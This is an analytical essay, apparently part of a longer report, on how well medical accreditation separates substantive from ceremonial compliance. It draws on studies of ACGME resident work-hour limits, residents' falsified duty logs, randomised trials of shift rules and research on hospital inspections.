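Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the organisations in a field comply in substance and 40% comply ceremonially. The accreditor passes 98% of the first group and 90% of the second. An outsider who knows only these figures should be 60% confident that a given organisation complies in substance before its review, and about 62% confident after it passes.

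The table shows this calculation for 1,000 organisations. The last column shows the same calculation for a tougher review, which only 30% of ceremonial compliers pass.

| | Ceremonial compliers pass 90% of the time | Ceremonial compliers pass 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive compliers that pass (of 600) | 588 | 588 |
| Ceremonial compliers that pass (of 400) | 360 | 120 |
| All that pass | 948 | 708 |
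| Share of passes that are substantive | 588 / 948 = 62% | 588 / 708 = 83% |
| Share of failures that are ceremonial | 40 / 52 = 77% | 280 / 292 = 96% |

With the easier review, a pass raises her confidence from 60% to about 62%, which is hardly worth the cost of a site visit. With the tougher one, a pass raises it to about 83%. Failing more ceremonial compliers matters far more than helping good organisations to pass. Even if all 600 good organisations passed the easier review, her confidence would be only 62.5%.

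Even the easier review has some use. Failing it is strong evidence of ceremonial compliance, but only 52 organisations in 1,000 fail, so the outsider rarely gets that evidence. The review might also make organisations behave better, which would raise the 60% itself. The calculation leaves out this effect.

A long record of passes is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if each review were an independent test, an organisation would have to pass the easier one 14 times in a row to justify as much confidence as one pass of the tougher one. With reviews eight years apart, that would take more than a century. Real reviews aren't independent, because an organisation that has learned how to satisfy the accreditor once can do the same next time.

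No accreditor publishes the pass rate among ceremonial compliers, which is the figure that matters most here. To estimate it, someone would have to measure what accredited organisations do without relying on the accreditor's review, then check what share of the ceremonial compliers had passed.

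## Resident work-hour limits as a test of ceremonial compliance

Researchers have made roughly that kind of measurement for one set of rules, the ACGME's limits on how long residents may work. These limits suit the purpose because they are numerical. Two inspectors could disagree about whether a resident was well supervised, but a resident who averaged 92 hours a week for a month was over the limit. Parking records or computer logs from that month may also be available to check against the resident's own report.

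### The limits since 2003

In 2001, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to regulate residents' hours, according to *Resident perspectives on duty hour limits and attributes of their learning environment*, by Philibert (2014) of the ACGME. The government let the profession regulate itself instead, and the ACGME's first limits for all specialties took effect in July 2003. The ACGME therefore had a reason to want good compliance figures, since bad ones would have strengthened the case for a federal law.

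The ACGME has changed the limits twice since then. Lark, Airhart and colleagues describe the 2003 and 2011 versions in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*. The main change in 2011 was a 16-hour cap on shifts for interns (first-year residents). According to *Assessing Physicians’ Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, the ACGME went back to 24 hours in 2017, after a randomised trial found that patients did no worse under more flexible schedules. The last column of the table comes from the ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026).

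| | From 2003 | From 2011 | In force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per week, averaged over four weeks | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Longest continuous stretch, interns | 24 hours, plus 6 for handover and teaching | 16 hours | 24 hours, plus 4 for handover and teaching |
| Longest continuous stretch, other residents | 24 hours, plus 6 | 24 hours, plus 4 | 24 hours, plus 4 |
| Days off, averaged over four weeks | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
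| Rest between shifts | 10 hours | 8 hours, or 14 after a long shift | 8 hours recommended, 14 required after 24 hours on call in the hospital |

Because the limit applies to a four-week average, a resident can work 95 hours a week for three weeks and stay within it by working 35 in the fourth.

The 80-hour limit now includes clinical work done from home, such as writing up notes in the evening. Residents are supposed to track and report this time, but the programme doesn't have to document it. Residents may also stay past the end of a shift for a single very sick patient, if they do so on their own initiative and count the time. An inspector would find it hard to tell a resident who chose to stay from one who knew the senior surgeon expected it.

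### Two accounts of the first year

By the ACGME's account, the limits worked almost at once. It found 5% of programmes out of compliance in 2003–04, and only 3.3% of surveyed residents reported working more than 80 hours a week. *Resident work-hour limits still a struggle one year into restrictions* (Croasdale, 2004) quotes the ACGME's executive director, David Leach, as saying that programmes had too much money at stake to risk losing accreditation.

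Landrigan, Barger and colleagues (2006) got a very different answer in *Interns’ Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits*. They recruited graduating medical students by email before their internships began, then asked them every month how many hours they had worked and slept. The survey did not mention the ACGME's limits, and it mixed the questions about hours with others about caffeine, car crashes and needlestick injuries. As a check, a random 7% of participants in the first year kept daily work diaries. These agreed fairly well with their monthly answers on total hours (a correlation of 0.76) and very well on the number of extended shifts (0.94).

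Of the 1,278 interns who took part in the first year of the limits, 83.6% reported breaking a limit in at least one month. About two-thirds had worked more than 30 hours in a row. About 43% had averaged more than 80 hours a week over four weeks, and nearly 44% had gone without the required days off.

### Where the gap comes from

The contrast between 83.6% and 5% means little, because the first is the share of interns who broke any of three rules at any time in the year, and the second is the share of programmes that the ACGME judged out of compliance overall. The next table covers only the 80-hour limit and shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

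| What is counted, 2003–04 | Who counted | Share over the 80-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes where at least one intern reported a breach | Landrigan and colleagues | 69.7% |
| Interns who reported at least one breach during the year | Landrigan and colleagues | 43.0% |
| Months that interns spent entirely on hospital wards and similar inpatient work | Landrigan and colleagues | 38.7% |
| All months, including holidays and clinic work | Landrigan and colleagues | 21.8% |
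| Residents of all years who reported a breach in the past four weeks | ACGME survey | 3.3% |
| Programmes cited after a full review | ACGME | 2.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the ACGME's 3.3% and the interns' two monthly figures, since all three cover about four weeks. By that measure, the interns' rate was seven to twelve times the ACGME's. The gap is still large, but some of it must come from comparing interns with residents of all years, whose hours may differ.

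Inside Higher Ed reported at the time that the ACGME objected to the Harvard researchers' "zero tolerance" standard, under which a hospital was in violation if one resident exceeded the limits. The ACGME cited a programme only when it fell short of substantial compliance. This explains a good deal of the difference between the figures for programmes. Leach told Croasdale (2006), in *Study finds widespread resident work-hour violations*, that the ACGME would have found 25% of its programmes in violation, rather than 5%, if it had used the study's standard. But at least one intern reported a breach in 85% of the programmes in the study, and the threshold can't explain the gap between 25% and 85%.

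Most breaches of the 80-hour limit were by interns who exceeded it more than once. The 549 interns who exceeded the limit did so in a total of 1,865 months, an average of 3.4 months each, even though the average participant submitted fewer than seven monthly reports. The limit is averaged over four weeks, so one long week isn't enough to break it.

Another objection was that the interns had volunteered. The researchers' emails were meant to reach 18,806 students in 2003, and only 6.8% signed up and completed the first survey. People who worry about long hours are probably more likely to join a study of work, health and safety. But these interns joined before they had worked a day in their programmes, so they can't have signed up out of anger about their own schedules. If the ACGME's 3.3% were correct for all interns, those who stayed out of the study would have exceeded the 80-hour limit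 in about 2% of months, one-eleventh of the rate among the volunteers. It's hard to believe that self-selection alone could produce that gap. Some interns also told the researchers they had been too busy to fill in the survey in their worst months, which would push the study's figures down.

The remaining possible explanation is how the two surveys asked their questions. The ACGME's questions were plainly about compliance, for example how many times a resident had worked more than 30 hours without a break, and anyone who had been through orientation would know which answer was compliant. Landrigan and colleagues think differences in survey method probably explain much of the gap. The American Medical Association, which doesn't decide whether a residency keeps its accreditation, asked 1,010 residents about their most recent rotation, and 11% said they had worked more than 80 hours a week.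 This is about three times the ACGME's figure and half the interns' rate across all months, and it may be the best estimate for residents as a whole.

### Working hours did fall

Residents worked fewer hours after the limits took effect in July 2003, so compliance was not purely ceremonial. Landrigan and colleagues had started their survey a year earlier, which let them compare one year's interns with the next.

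| Reported by interns | 2002–03 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours per week | 70.7 | 66.6 |
| Weeks of more than 80 hours | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| Weeks of 100 hours or more | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| Average length of an extended shift, in hours | 32.1 | 29.9 |
| Average sleep per night, in hours | 5.91 | 6.27 |

Average weekly hours fell by only 6%, but weeks of 100 hours or more fell by about two-thirds. The hospitals seem to have dealt with the most extreme schedules first, as one would hope. The average extended shift also fell to just under the 30-hour limit, so at least some hospitals were rewriting schedules with the rule in mind. The share of monthly reports with any breach also fell during the first year, from 48.8% in July to 38.0% in May.

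The longest time that interns went without sleep in a month stayed at about 25 hours, and they slept slightly less during extended shifts. The study had no comparison group, and a smaller share of students volunteered in the second year than in the first, so the limits may not explain the whole change.

Hospitals in New York and Puerto Rico offer a rough comparison because laws backed by civil penalties already limited residents' hours there. Interns reported shifts of more than 30 hours at 37.5% of the hospitals in those two places and at 84.1% elsewhere. In New York, an independent group also made unannounced visits, and the public could see which programmes it had cited. This looks like good evidence for outside enforcement, with two reservations. First, the laws capped shifts at 24 hours, so a shift had to run well past the legal limit to exceed 30. Second, interns reported exceeding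 the 80-hour limit at 72% of the hospitals covered by the laws and 83% of the others, a much smaller difference that could easily be due to chance because the first group had only 32 hospitals.

### Why residents falsify their hours

Residents usually report their hours twice, in a detailed log for their own programme and in the ACGME's annual survey. In 2004 Croasdale spoke to a chief surgical resident who worked more than 100 hours in a week. He sent his juniors home on time, stayed because nobody could take over his patients, and recorded 12-hour days when he had worked 15. He said the senior doctors chose to ignore this.

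In *Duty Hour Reporting*, Byrne, Loo and Giang (2015) studied how common it was for residents to falsify their hours, and why they did it. They added questions to an anonymous yearly survey of residents at Loma Linda University in California, and 88% responded. Of the 549 who answered the question about falsification, 128 (23%) admitted to it, though 69 of them said they did it only rarely. The share who admitted it was 57% in general surgery and 41% in internal medicine, though some of the programmes were tiny. It was highest among first-year residents and fell with each year of training.

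Those who admitted it gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for a false report | Share |
|---|---|
| The programme would be in trouble with the ACGME | 41% |
| Fear of punishment | 27% |
| Pressure from a supervisor | 7% |
| The programme would be in trouble with the hospital's administration | 7% |
| Other | 17% |

The low figure for pressure from supervisors is the most revealing. A programme director who never asks anyone to lie may still receive false logs, because residents can foresee what an honest log might lead to. The director can then pass the false logs on in good faith, which makes it hard to decide who is at fault, and an inspector who looks for a guilty manager may not find one.

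The 23% is probably too low. Residents filled in the survey during mandatory training sessions run by their employer, and Byrne and colleagues accept that some may not have felt safe telling the truth. They contrast their result with 43% in earlier work, including a 2013 national survey by Drolet and colleagues, *Compliance and falsification of duty hours*, which also found that junior residents misreported more often than senior ones. But the 43% is the share of residents who had ever falsified a report, not the share of reports that are false. At Loma Linda, only 20 of the 549 residents said they falsified reports frequently or always.

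Most of these residents were hiding extra hours spent on patient care. When Byrne and colleagues asked about the main cause of breaches, the two most common answers were having too many patients and having one who was very ill. The title of a 2010 paper by Szymczak, Brooks and colleagues, *To leave or to lie*, describes the choice a resident faces when a shift ends and a patient is getting worse. The resident can hand over to a colleague who has never met the patient, or stay and then either report a breach or write down a false time. Byrne and colleagues take the earlier work to suggest that residents may find a false entry less shameful than leaving a patient who needs them.

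Some residents may have lied about hours that the rules allowed. Residents beyond their first year could already extend a shift to look after a single patient, but only 31% at Loma Linda knew of anyone who had used this option, and 13% didn't know what it was.

### Self-reports against other records

Surveys about lying rely on respondents to admit that they lied. Other researchers have compared residents' logs with records that the residents don't write.

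*Duty-hours monitoring revisited* (Buum, Duran-Nelson and Menk, 2013) used time stamps from residents' parking cards and found more breaches of work-hour limits than residents had reported. Parking times are a crude measure of working hours, because residents may sleep, eat or study while their cars are in the garage. But concern about complying with ACGME rules is less likely to affect when residents drive out than what they report.

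An earlier comparison found no such difference. Todd and Fahy (2010), in *How accurate are self-reported resident duty hours?*, followed 22 surgical residents at one hospital for a month and compared their self-reported hours with records from an electronic clock, which they operated by swiping their identity badges. The number of breaches across 450 work periods did not differ significantly between the two methods, but with so few residents, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The clock also relies on residents' honesty, since a resident who wants to conceal extra hours can swipe out and go back to the ward. Todd and Fahy acknowledge that residents may be able to manipulate both systems.

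Electronic health records are harder to falsify. The hospital's computer stores a time stamp whenever a doctor opens a chart or orders a test, and residents can't do their work without leaving hundreds of these. Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, used the time stamps to reconstruct every shift that paediatric residents worked on inpatient rotations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2015–16. They counted the shifts that were too long and the rest periods that were too short, then compared each resident's count with the count from the resident's own logs over four-week blocks.

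Computer records showed more breaches than the resident had reported in 36.8% of the 603 blocks that could be compared, and fewer in 17.9%. The two counts matched in the remaining 45%. The difference was largest among senior residents doing front-line work, who averaged 2.4 breaches per block in the computer records and 1.5 in their own reports. Interns averaged 0.6 and 0.5. This doesn't fit very well with the surveys, which found that the most junior residents were the most likely to falsify their reports.

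Some of the missing breaches were honest mistakes. When a shift ran over, the median overrun was 36 minutes, which a tired resident filling in a week of shifts from memory could easily round away. But memory errors alone should produce about as much over-reporting as under-reporting, and under-reporting was twice as common. The true imbalance may be larger, because the method misses any work done before the first login or after the last. Dziorny and colleagues also had to leave out another 168 blocks in which residents had logged no shifts, so for a month at a time the programme didn't know how long those residents worked.

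Other studies of computer records have mixed results. Dziorny and colleagues cite one from an intensive care unit in New York where residents reported 7.3% *more* hours than the computer showed. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) examined when residents at a single academic hospital used the electronic record. Night teams stopped abruptly at 7 a.m., but day teams were often still active after 11 p.m., which left them less than the required eight hours before their next shift.

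Soleimani and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Measurement of Trainee Work Hours*, built a similar tool for internal medicine residents in 2018–19 and tried to include work done outside the hospital. They estimated average weeks of 57 hours in the first year of training, 70 in the second and 64 in the third, all well below the 80-hour limit. They concluded that computer records closely match what residents report. These results are reassuring about internal medicine at one institution, but they can't establish whether residents report their hours honestly, because the researchers judged the tool against those same reports.

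These studies suggest that residents' logs are roughly accurate for total hours but less reliable for breaches, which are what an accreditor mainly cares about. Each comparison comes from one or a few hospitals, and hospitals that agree to have their records checked may be better than average. Programmes could check their own logs in the same way, but the 2021 editorial *Measuring Trainee Duty Hours* states that most still rely on self-report, and calls the accuracy of self-report "dubious".

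### What a truthful report costs

A second-year surgical resident who averages 90 hours a week has little to gain by reporting it on the ACGME's survey. The ACGME may do nothing. If it acts, her programme may end up on probation or worse, her own qualification will come from a programme with a damaged reputation, and her colleagues may blame her. Any improvement will probably come slowly and benefit the residents who follow her. When the limits were new, the ACGME visited each programme about once every 3.7 years on average, while many residencies last only three. It now reviews survey data every year, so she might benefit herself, but the risks are much the same.

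The ACGME's survey is confidential, but in a programme with four residents in each year, a director can often guess who complained. Landrigan told Inside Higher Ed that residents had suffered retaliation for complaining, and that the ACGME discouraged honest answers by both collecting the data and enforcing the rules. He wanted a separate body for each task. Staff at an AI company would face a similar choice about whether to answer an auditor honestly, particularly if they owned shares in the company.

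A harsher penalty may therefore produce worse information. Leach thought programmes complied because they might lose accreditation. In the same article, Robert Phillips, a researcher on primary care policy, argued that the penalty was so severe that it kept residents quiet. They can both be right, because a programme director who fears the ACGME has a reason to shorten shifts, and the residents have a reason to hide the long ones that remain. When reported breaches fall, the ACGME can't tell how much of the fall is due to shorter shifts and how much to residents hiding long ones.

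The ACGME was much gentler than residents feared. By mid-June 2004 it had received 49 complaints about work hours. It dismissed 11 for lack of evidence, put off 14 until the next scheduled visit and arranged eight immediate visits. It put one programme on probation, proposed probation for another and warned a third. Residents who knew these figures might have been more willing to complain, but they might also have wondered whether it was worth the trouble.

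False reports also do more damage when the accreditor looks for a pattern before it acts. Suppose eight of a programme's 20 residents regularly exceed 80 hours. If all eight say so, the review committee sees a breach rate of 40%, which is an obvious problem. If five of them underreport their hours to stay within the limit, the committee sees only three breaches among 20 residents, which it could reasonably attribute to a busy month. The substantial-compliance threshold is sensible when residents report honestly, but when many don't, it filters out the few honest reports.

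Byrne and colleagues want the ACGME to tell programmes that honest reporting will not put their accreditation at risk. Residents would probably report more truthfully if they believed this. But a programme that could admit to 100-hour weeks without consequences would also have less reason to end them.

Hospitals find it much easier to enforce the paperwork than the limits themselves. Stanford Medicine's *Report non-compliance* page tells residents to record their hours accurately every week and warns that failure to record them can lead to suspension or dismissal. A missing entry is obvious, but a false one will pass unless somebody compares it with another record. A resident who works too long is therefore safer entering false hours than leaving the record blank.

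Some programmes do use the logs to change how people work. Philibert studied lists of strengths and weaknesses that residents drew up for ACGME site visitors in 2011. Residents who praised their programme's compliance described leaders who insisted on honest logs, read them and altered rotations when the hours were too long. These programmes also tended to have enough support staff and efficient clinics. Elsewhere, some residents spent a lot of time on logging and saw nothing change, and Philibert describes them as seeing the exercise as "ineffective". Others, who in Philibert's account saw it as "dishonest", were under strict orders to comply without the extra help they needed to do so.

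The same form can therefore be a management tool in one hospital and a ritual in another. Philibert's evidence also has a weakness, as she points out, because residents expecting an inspection may have hidden problems. Many criticised their programmes anyway. The residents hardly ever connected the work-hour limits with patient safety, even in programmes that followed them. Their safety concerns were nearly always about junior residents lacking supervision.

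## Whether accreditation improves training or patient care

A hospital can follow every work-hour rule without making its patients any safer. The ideal test of whether accreditation helps would compare accredited programmes with similar unaccredited ones. American medical training has almost no unaccredited programmes, because their graduates would struggle to get a licence. The ACGME also usually changes a rule for every programme at once, which leaves no comparison group.

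Researchers have therefore studied places where accreditation does vary, mainly foreign medical schools and American hospitals, and have run a few trials of individual ACGME rules. None of these studies measures the overall effect of LCME or ACGME accreditation.

### Examination results of foreign graduates

Almost a quarter of the doctors practising or training in the United States went to medical school abroad. They take the same licensing examinations as American graduates, so their results can be used to compare schools that have very different accreditors, or none.

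*The association between medical education accreditation and the examination performance* (van Zanten, 2015) compared countries that had a system for accrediting medical schools with countries that didn't, using first examination attempts from 2006 to 2010. The table gives pass rates for Step 1, the basic science examination, which about 67,000 people took.

| Where the school was | Countries with accreditation | Countries without |
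|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 74.0% (11 countries) | 38.4% (8 countries) |
| Everywhere else | 75.9% (66 countries) | 75.8% (33 countries) |
| All countries | 75.4% | 63.3% |

The overall gap comes almost entirely from the Caribbean. Accreditation made no visible difference in the other 99 countries, and adjusting for sex, native language and time since graduation didn't change this.

One explanation is that accreditation mostly keeps out very bad schools. Some schools in the eight Caribbean countries without accreditation were presumably very bad, and accreditation may make less difference where schools are already decent. But eight countries are a small sample, and their schools may also have admitted weaker students.

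The same study graded some of the accreditation systems. A panel of experts had agreed on 14 essential standards, and systems that used at least 80% of them got an A. Students under A-grade systems did better than students under B-grade systems in basic science and clinical skills, but worse in clinical knowledge. If more complete standards produced better doctors, one would expect students under A-grade systems to do better in all three.

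The later *Making the grade* (van Zanten, Boulet and Shiffer, 2022) covers 39,650 people who took the examinations between 2018 and 2020. It compares candidates from schools whose accreditor had approval from the World Federation for Medical Education, which inspects accreditors, with candidates from all other schools. On Step 1, 88.4% of the first group passed at the first attempt, compared with 78.6% of the second. The gap was eight percentage points in clinical skills and three in clinical knowledge. There was almost no gap in the part of the skills test that assessed communication with actors playing patients.

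These pass rates are not adjusted for any other factors. Van Zanten and colleagues had no data on students' ability before medical school, and they acknowledge that better schools may both seek accreditation and attract better students. Some of the researchers worked for the commission that certifies foreign graduates, which had already decided to require this kind of accreditation from 2024.

A stronger study would follow the same schools as they gained accreditation, or compare accredited schools with those that applied and failed. Van Zanten and colleagues recommend both. A study of LCME schools could check whether students' results rise before a visit and fall back afterwards. Some schools act on student complaints and repeat their surveys before the visitors arrive (Section 2), which shows that a visit prompts activity but not that the school's graduates become better doctors.

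### Trials of the work-hour rules

The evidence on work hours is much better, because researchers could randomly assign whole residency programmes to different rules. The FIRST trial did this with 119 surgery programmes and iCOMPARE with 63 in internal medicine. In both trials, some programmes kept the ACGME's 2011 rules, including the 16-hour cap on interns' shifts. The others could ignore the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts, but still had to keep to the 80-hour weekly limit.

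Lark and colleagues report that patients under the flexible rules did no worse in either trial. The reviewers had conflicts of interest, because the ACGME commissioned their review and one of them, Karl Bilimoria, led the FIRST trial.

"No worse" meant that iCOMPARE could rule out an extra rise in the 30-day death rate of one percentage point or more under the flexible rules, a limit set beforehand. Among Medicare patients, the death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones, so the standard programmes improved by 0.4 points more. Allowing for chance, the true difference could have been as large as 0.93 points, just inside the limit.

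Longer shifts probably didn't cause a large rise in deaths. But the result is compatible both with no extra deaths and with four extra deaths per thousand patients, which would be a lot.

There are other reasons to be careful with these trials. Surgical residents in the flexible programmes used their extra freedom only once or twice a month, so the two groups may have worked fairly similar schedules. Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher in Boston, told the journalist Gene Emery that both groups in iCOMPARE were exhausted, and compared the trial to "studying the dangers of smoking but letting everyone smoke." Hospital-wide deaths are also a blunt measure of what interns do, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of their mistakes.

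Interns and programme directors judged flexible duty hours differently. According to I.M. Matters' *Flexible duty-hour policies associated with higher dissatisfaction among interns* (2018), interns in iCOMPARE's flexible programmes had about two and a half times the odds of being dissatisfied with their overall well-being as interns in standard programmes, though only 49% of trainees answered that survey. Directors of the flexible programmes were much less likely than other directors to be dissatisfied with how training went. Interns in both groups spent similar shares of their time on patients and on education. Their average test scores were 68.9% under flexible rules and 69.4% under standard ones, but the results don't exclude a gap of more than two points.

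The cap doesn't seem to have given interns more sleep either. Several hundred of them wore sleep monitors for about two weeks. They averaged around seven hours a day whether or not they worked the longer shifts, according to Penn Medicine, whose researchers helped run the trial.

A third trial, ROSTERS, produced the most awkward result for supporters of shorter shifts. It assigned paediatric residents in intensive care units at six hospitals either to shifts of 24 hours or more or to shifts of no more than about 16. Residents on the shorter shifts slept more and did better on alertness tests, but independent reviewers of the records found that they made serious errors with patients more often. The lead author was Christopher Landrigan, whose survey of interns had embarrassed the ACGME in 2006.

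Lark and colleagues suggest that the extra errors may have come from more handovers between residents and from doing the same work in less time. Results varied a lot between hospitals, and shorter shifts had worse results where residents had more patients. This looks like a means-ends gap that a hospital could perhaps close by hiring more doctors.

Residents' own reports, by contrast, suggest that patient safety improved. Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes* summarises national surveys from 2002–07 and from 2014–17, when the 16-hour cap was in force. Reports of medical errors and other harm to patients fell by more than a third between the two periods, and reports of fatal errors fell by almost two-thirds. It's hard to attribute the whole drop to the cap, because hospitals changed in many other ways over those years and residents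 may not notice or admit every mistake.

Deaths and readmissions fell nationally after the 2011 limits, but they fell just as much at hospitals that did little teaching, according to a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site. A before-and-after comparison of teaching hospitals alone would have given the misleading impression that the limits worked.

### The 80-hour week and the change of 2017

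None of these trials tested the 80-hour week, because FIRST and iCOMPARE kept it in both groups and ROSTERS varied only the length of shifts. The evidence for the limit comes from weaker kinds of study, which mostly agree. Residents who work more than 80 hours report more needlestick injuries, more near-misses on the road and more errors.

Residents also work fewer hours than they used to. Philibert, in *What Is Known* (2016), reviewed 30 influential articles and found that internal medicine residents' weekly hours fell from more than 85 when the 2003 limits took effect to about 65. (Landrigan's survey gave a lower starting figure, but it covered interns in every specialty and included holidays.) She thinks this reduction may account for most of the benefits attributed to the ACGME's rules.

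The same articles also report that residents who complied with the limits felt busier and more stressed, and attended less teaching. Some hospitals set aside time for naps during long shifts, but in two studies residents slept no more than before, apparently because they felt they should be looking after their patients.

There is less evidence on what happened after the ACGME dropped the 16-hour cap in 2017. Lark and colleagues found no study of the change that covered several institutions, so they rely on earlier trials that tested the same relaxation before it took effect. Staff in a trial know that researchers are watching their schedules, so the results may not hold outside one. In September 2025 the ACGME announced a study by Hunt and colleagues that compares hospital quality and patients' experience at teaching and non-teaching hospitals before and after 2017. The non-teaching hospitals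 provide a comparison group, which the study needs because no residencies were unaffected by the change, but its measures capture tired interns' mistakes only indirectly.

### What happens when hospital inspectors arrive

Hospitals have their own accreditors, separate from the ACGME. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must be accredited by an approved private body or pass a state agency's inspection. About three-quarters choose accreditation, and most of those use the Joint Commission, whose inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months.

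*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used surprise inspections at 1,984 hospitals as a natural experiment. It compared Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.22.

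That is about one fewer death per 800 admissions, or some 290 fewer among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. The drop was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 percentage points. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, and the patients were similar, so hospitals probably weren't turning away the sickest. Barnett and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 random sets of inspection dates to check that the result wasn't a fluke, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with random dates.

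The hospitals were accredited in the other weeks too, so this is the effect of having inspectors in the building, and it disappeared when they left. If the result is right, staff were able to keep slightly more patients alive but did so for only about a week. This supports surprise visits, but it weighs against the idea that accreditation changes habits.

The drop also doesn't seem to come from anything the inspectors check. Infections and other standard safety measures didn't improve significantly. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports the researchers' guess that staff were more vigilant under observation. An accreditor would find it hard to require general vigilance and verify it with documents.

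### Accredited hospitals against state-inspected ones

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. It covered 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 or over.

| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
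| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' ratings, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in medical deaths would have met the usual threshold, but not the stricter one they used because they were making several comparisons. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did about as well as those accredited by another private organisation.

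Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that the state-inspected and Joint Commission hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, whereas 216 of the Joint Commission hospitals were. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing data didn't record how ill each patient was on arrival. Lam and colleagues did adjust for size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but adjustment can do little when one group has no major teaching hospitals.

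Pellegrini then applies the difference in medical deaths to the roughly three million patients concerned and gets 12,000 fewer deaths at accredited hospitals. This makes sense only if every flaw in the comparison makes accredited hospitals look worse than they are. Some flaws probably make them look better, since state-inspected hospitals more often lack an intensive care unit, which could raise their death rates regardless of who inspected them.

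State agencies also inspect their hospitals, and Lam and colleagues say these inspections are annual and unannounced. The study therefore compares two kinds of outside inspection, and we can learn little from a small difference between them about what would happen without any outside inspection.

Defenders of accreditation can point to the number of favourable studies. Pellegrini reports the Joint Commission's own count, in which 135 of 170 articles favoured accreditation or certification. A 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, includes 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five did not, and none found overall harm. But a tally gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish dull results.

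Results from individual countries also conflict. In South Korea, deaths from heart attack and stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. The study compared deaths before and after accreditation, and treatment for both conditions may have been improving anyway. A Mexican evaluation with a stronger design, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024), found no clear improvement and a possible rise in deaths. The rise could be because accredited hospitals started to receive sicker patients, but deaths also rose among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill.

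### The cost in time and paperwork

Nobody seems to have published a total for what LCME and ACGME accreditation costs schools and hospitals. Most of the cost is staff time, which is easy to overlook because staff take it from other work. One extra hour of paperwork a year for every ACGME programme would add about 14,000 hours, or seven full-time jobs.

For *The link between quality and accreditation of residency programs*, dos Santos, Snell and Nunes (2017) interviewed 11 Canadian doctors who had inspected residencies and been inspected themselves. An inspector might get more than 1,000 pages to read in about a week, and one described working until 2 a.m. as "such a waste of my time". Some thought the visits were a kind of theatre and that the documents didn't match what happened in the programme, and all 11 wanted the system to change.

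They still thought accreditation benefited programmes. One programme director had learned as an inspector how much residents' opinions counted, and now dealt with their complaints right away. The group was small and came from a single institution, and people who volunteer as inspectors probably believe in inspection, but the example plausibly shows how a visit to one programme could improve another.

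Goettler is much angrier in *This Year I Lied* (2020). Goettler ran a surgical residency in North Carolina with excellent board results, but the ACGME cited it over the "structure of our rotations" and its "environment of inquiry" without defining either term. The citations created more work for the director and coordinator and, in Goettler's view, did nothing for the residents. Goettler would have welcomed a citation for having too few administrative staff, because it could have helped get money from the hospital, but the ACGME didn't issue one. The title refers to the ACGME's survey, on which Goettler answered every question falsely after concluding that honest answers led to citations.

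The complaint is partly persuasive. It is hard to act on a citation that doesn't specify the problem, and Goettler is right to want evidence that requirements improve training. But a programme with good board results can still have other problems (Section 3). The ACGME has shortened its common requirements and dropped the self-study, so it seems to accept some of the criticism about burden.

### Minimum standards and deterrence

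Accreditors and their defenders reply that such studies measure the wrong thing. Much of accreditation exists to enforce a minimum, which affects only programmes that would otherwise fall below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of schools would lower their standards without an accreditor, and that the pass rate on the licensing examination at those schools would fall from 95% to 50%. The national pass rate would drop by only 0.9 percentage points. Most studies would miss that drop, but the lower standards would seriously harm the students at those schools and perhaps their patients.

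Deterrence is also hard to detect. If a dean hires more teachers because an accreditation visit is two years away, a study that starts with the visit would count those teachers as part of the school's baseline. The Canadian inspectors thought that simply having standards, and someone to check them, helped every programme.

This argument is reasonable, and the Caribbean results give it some support, but almost any disappointing result is compatible with it. A fairer test would compare the worst tenth of schools under different systems instead of the averages. Even if the argument is right, it justifies a short list of essential requirements much better than everything in the LCME's long questionnaire.

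### Which effects have support

| Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Residents work fewer hours because of the limits | Good support, though other changes may have contributed |
| Fewer hospital patients die while inspectors are present | Supported by one large study; the effect is small and temporary |
| Capping interns' shifts at 16 hours prevents many deaths | Two trials make a large benefit unlikely but leave room for a small one |
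| Keeping residents under 80 hours a week prevents injuries and errors | Consistent correlations, mostly from residents' own reports |
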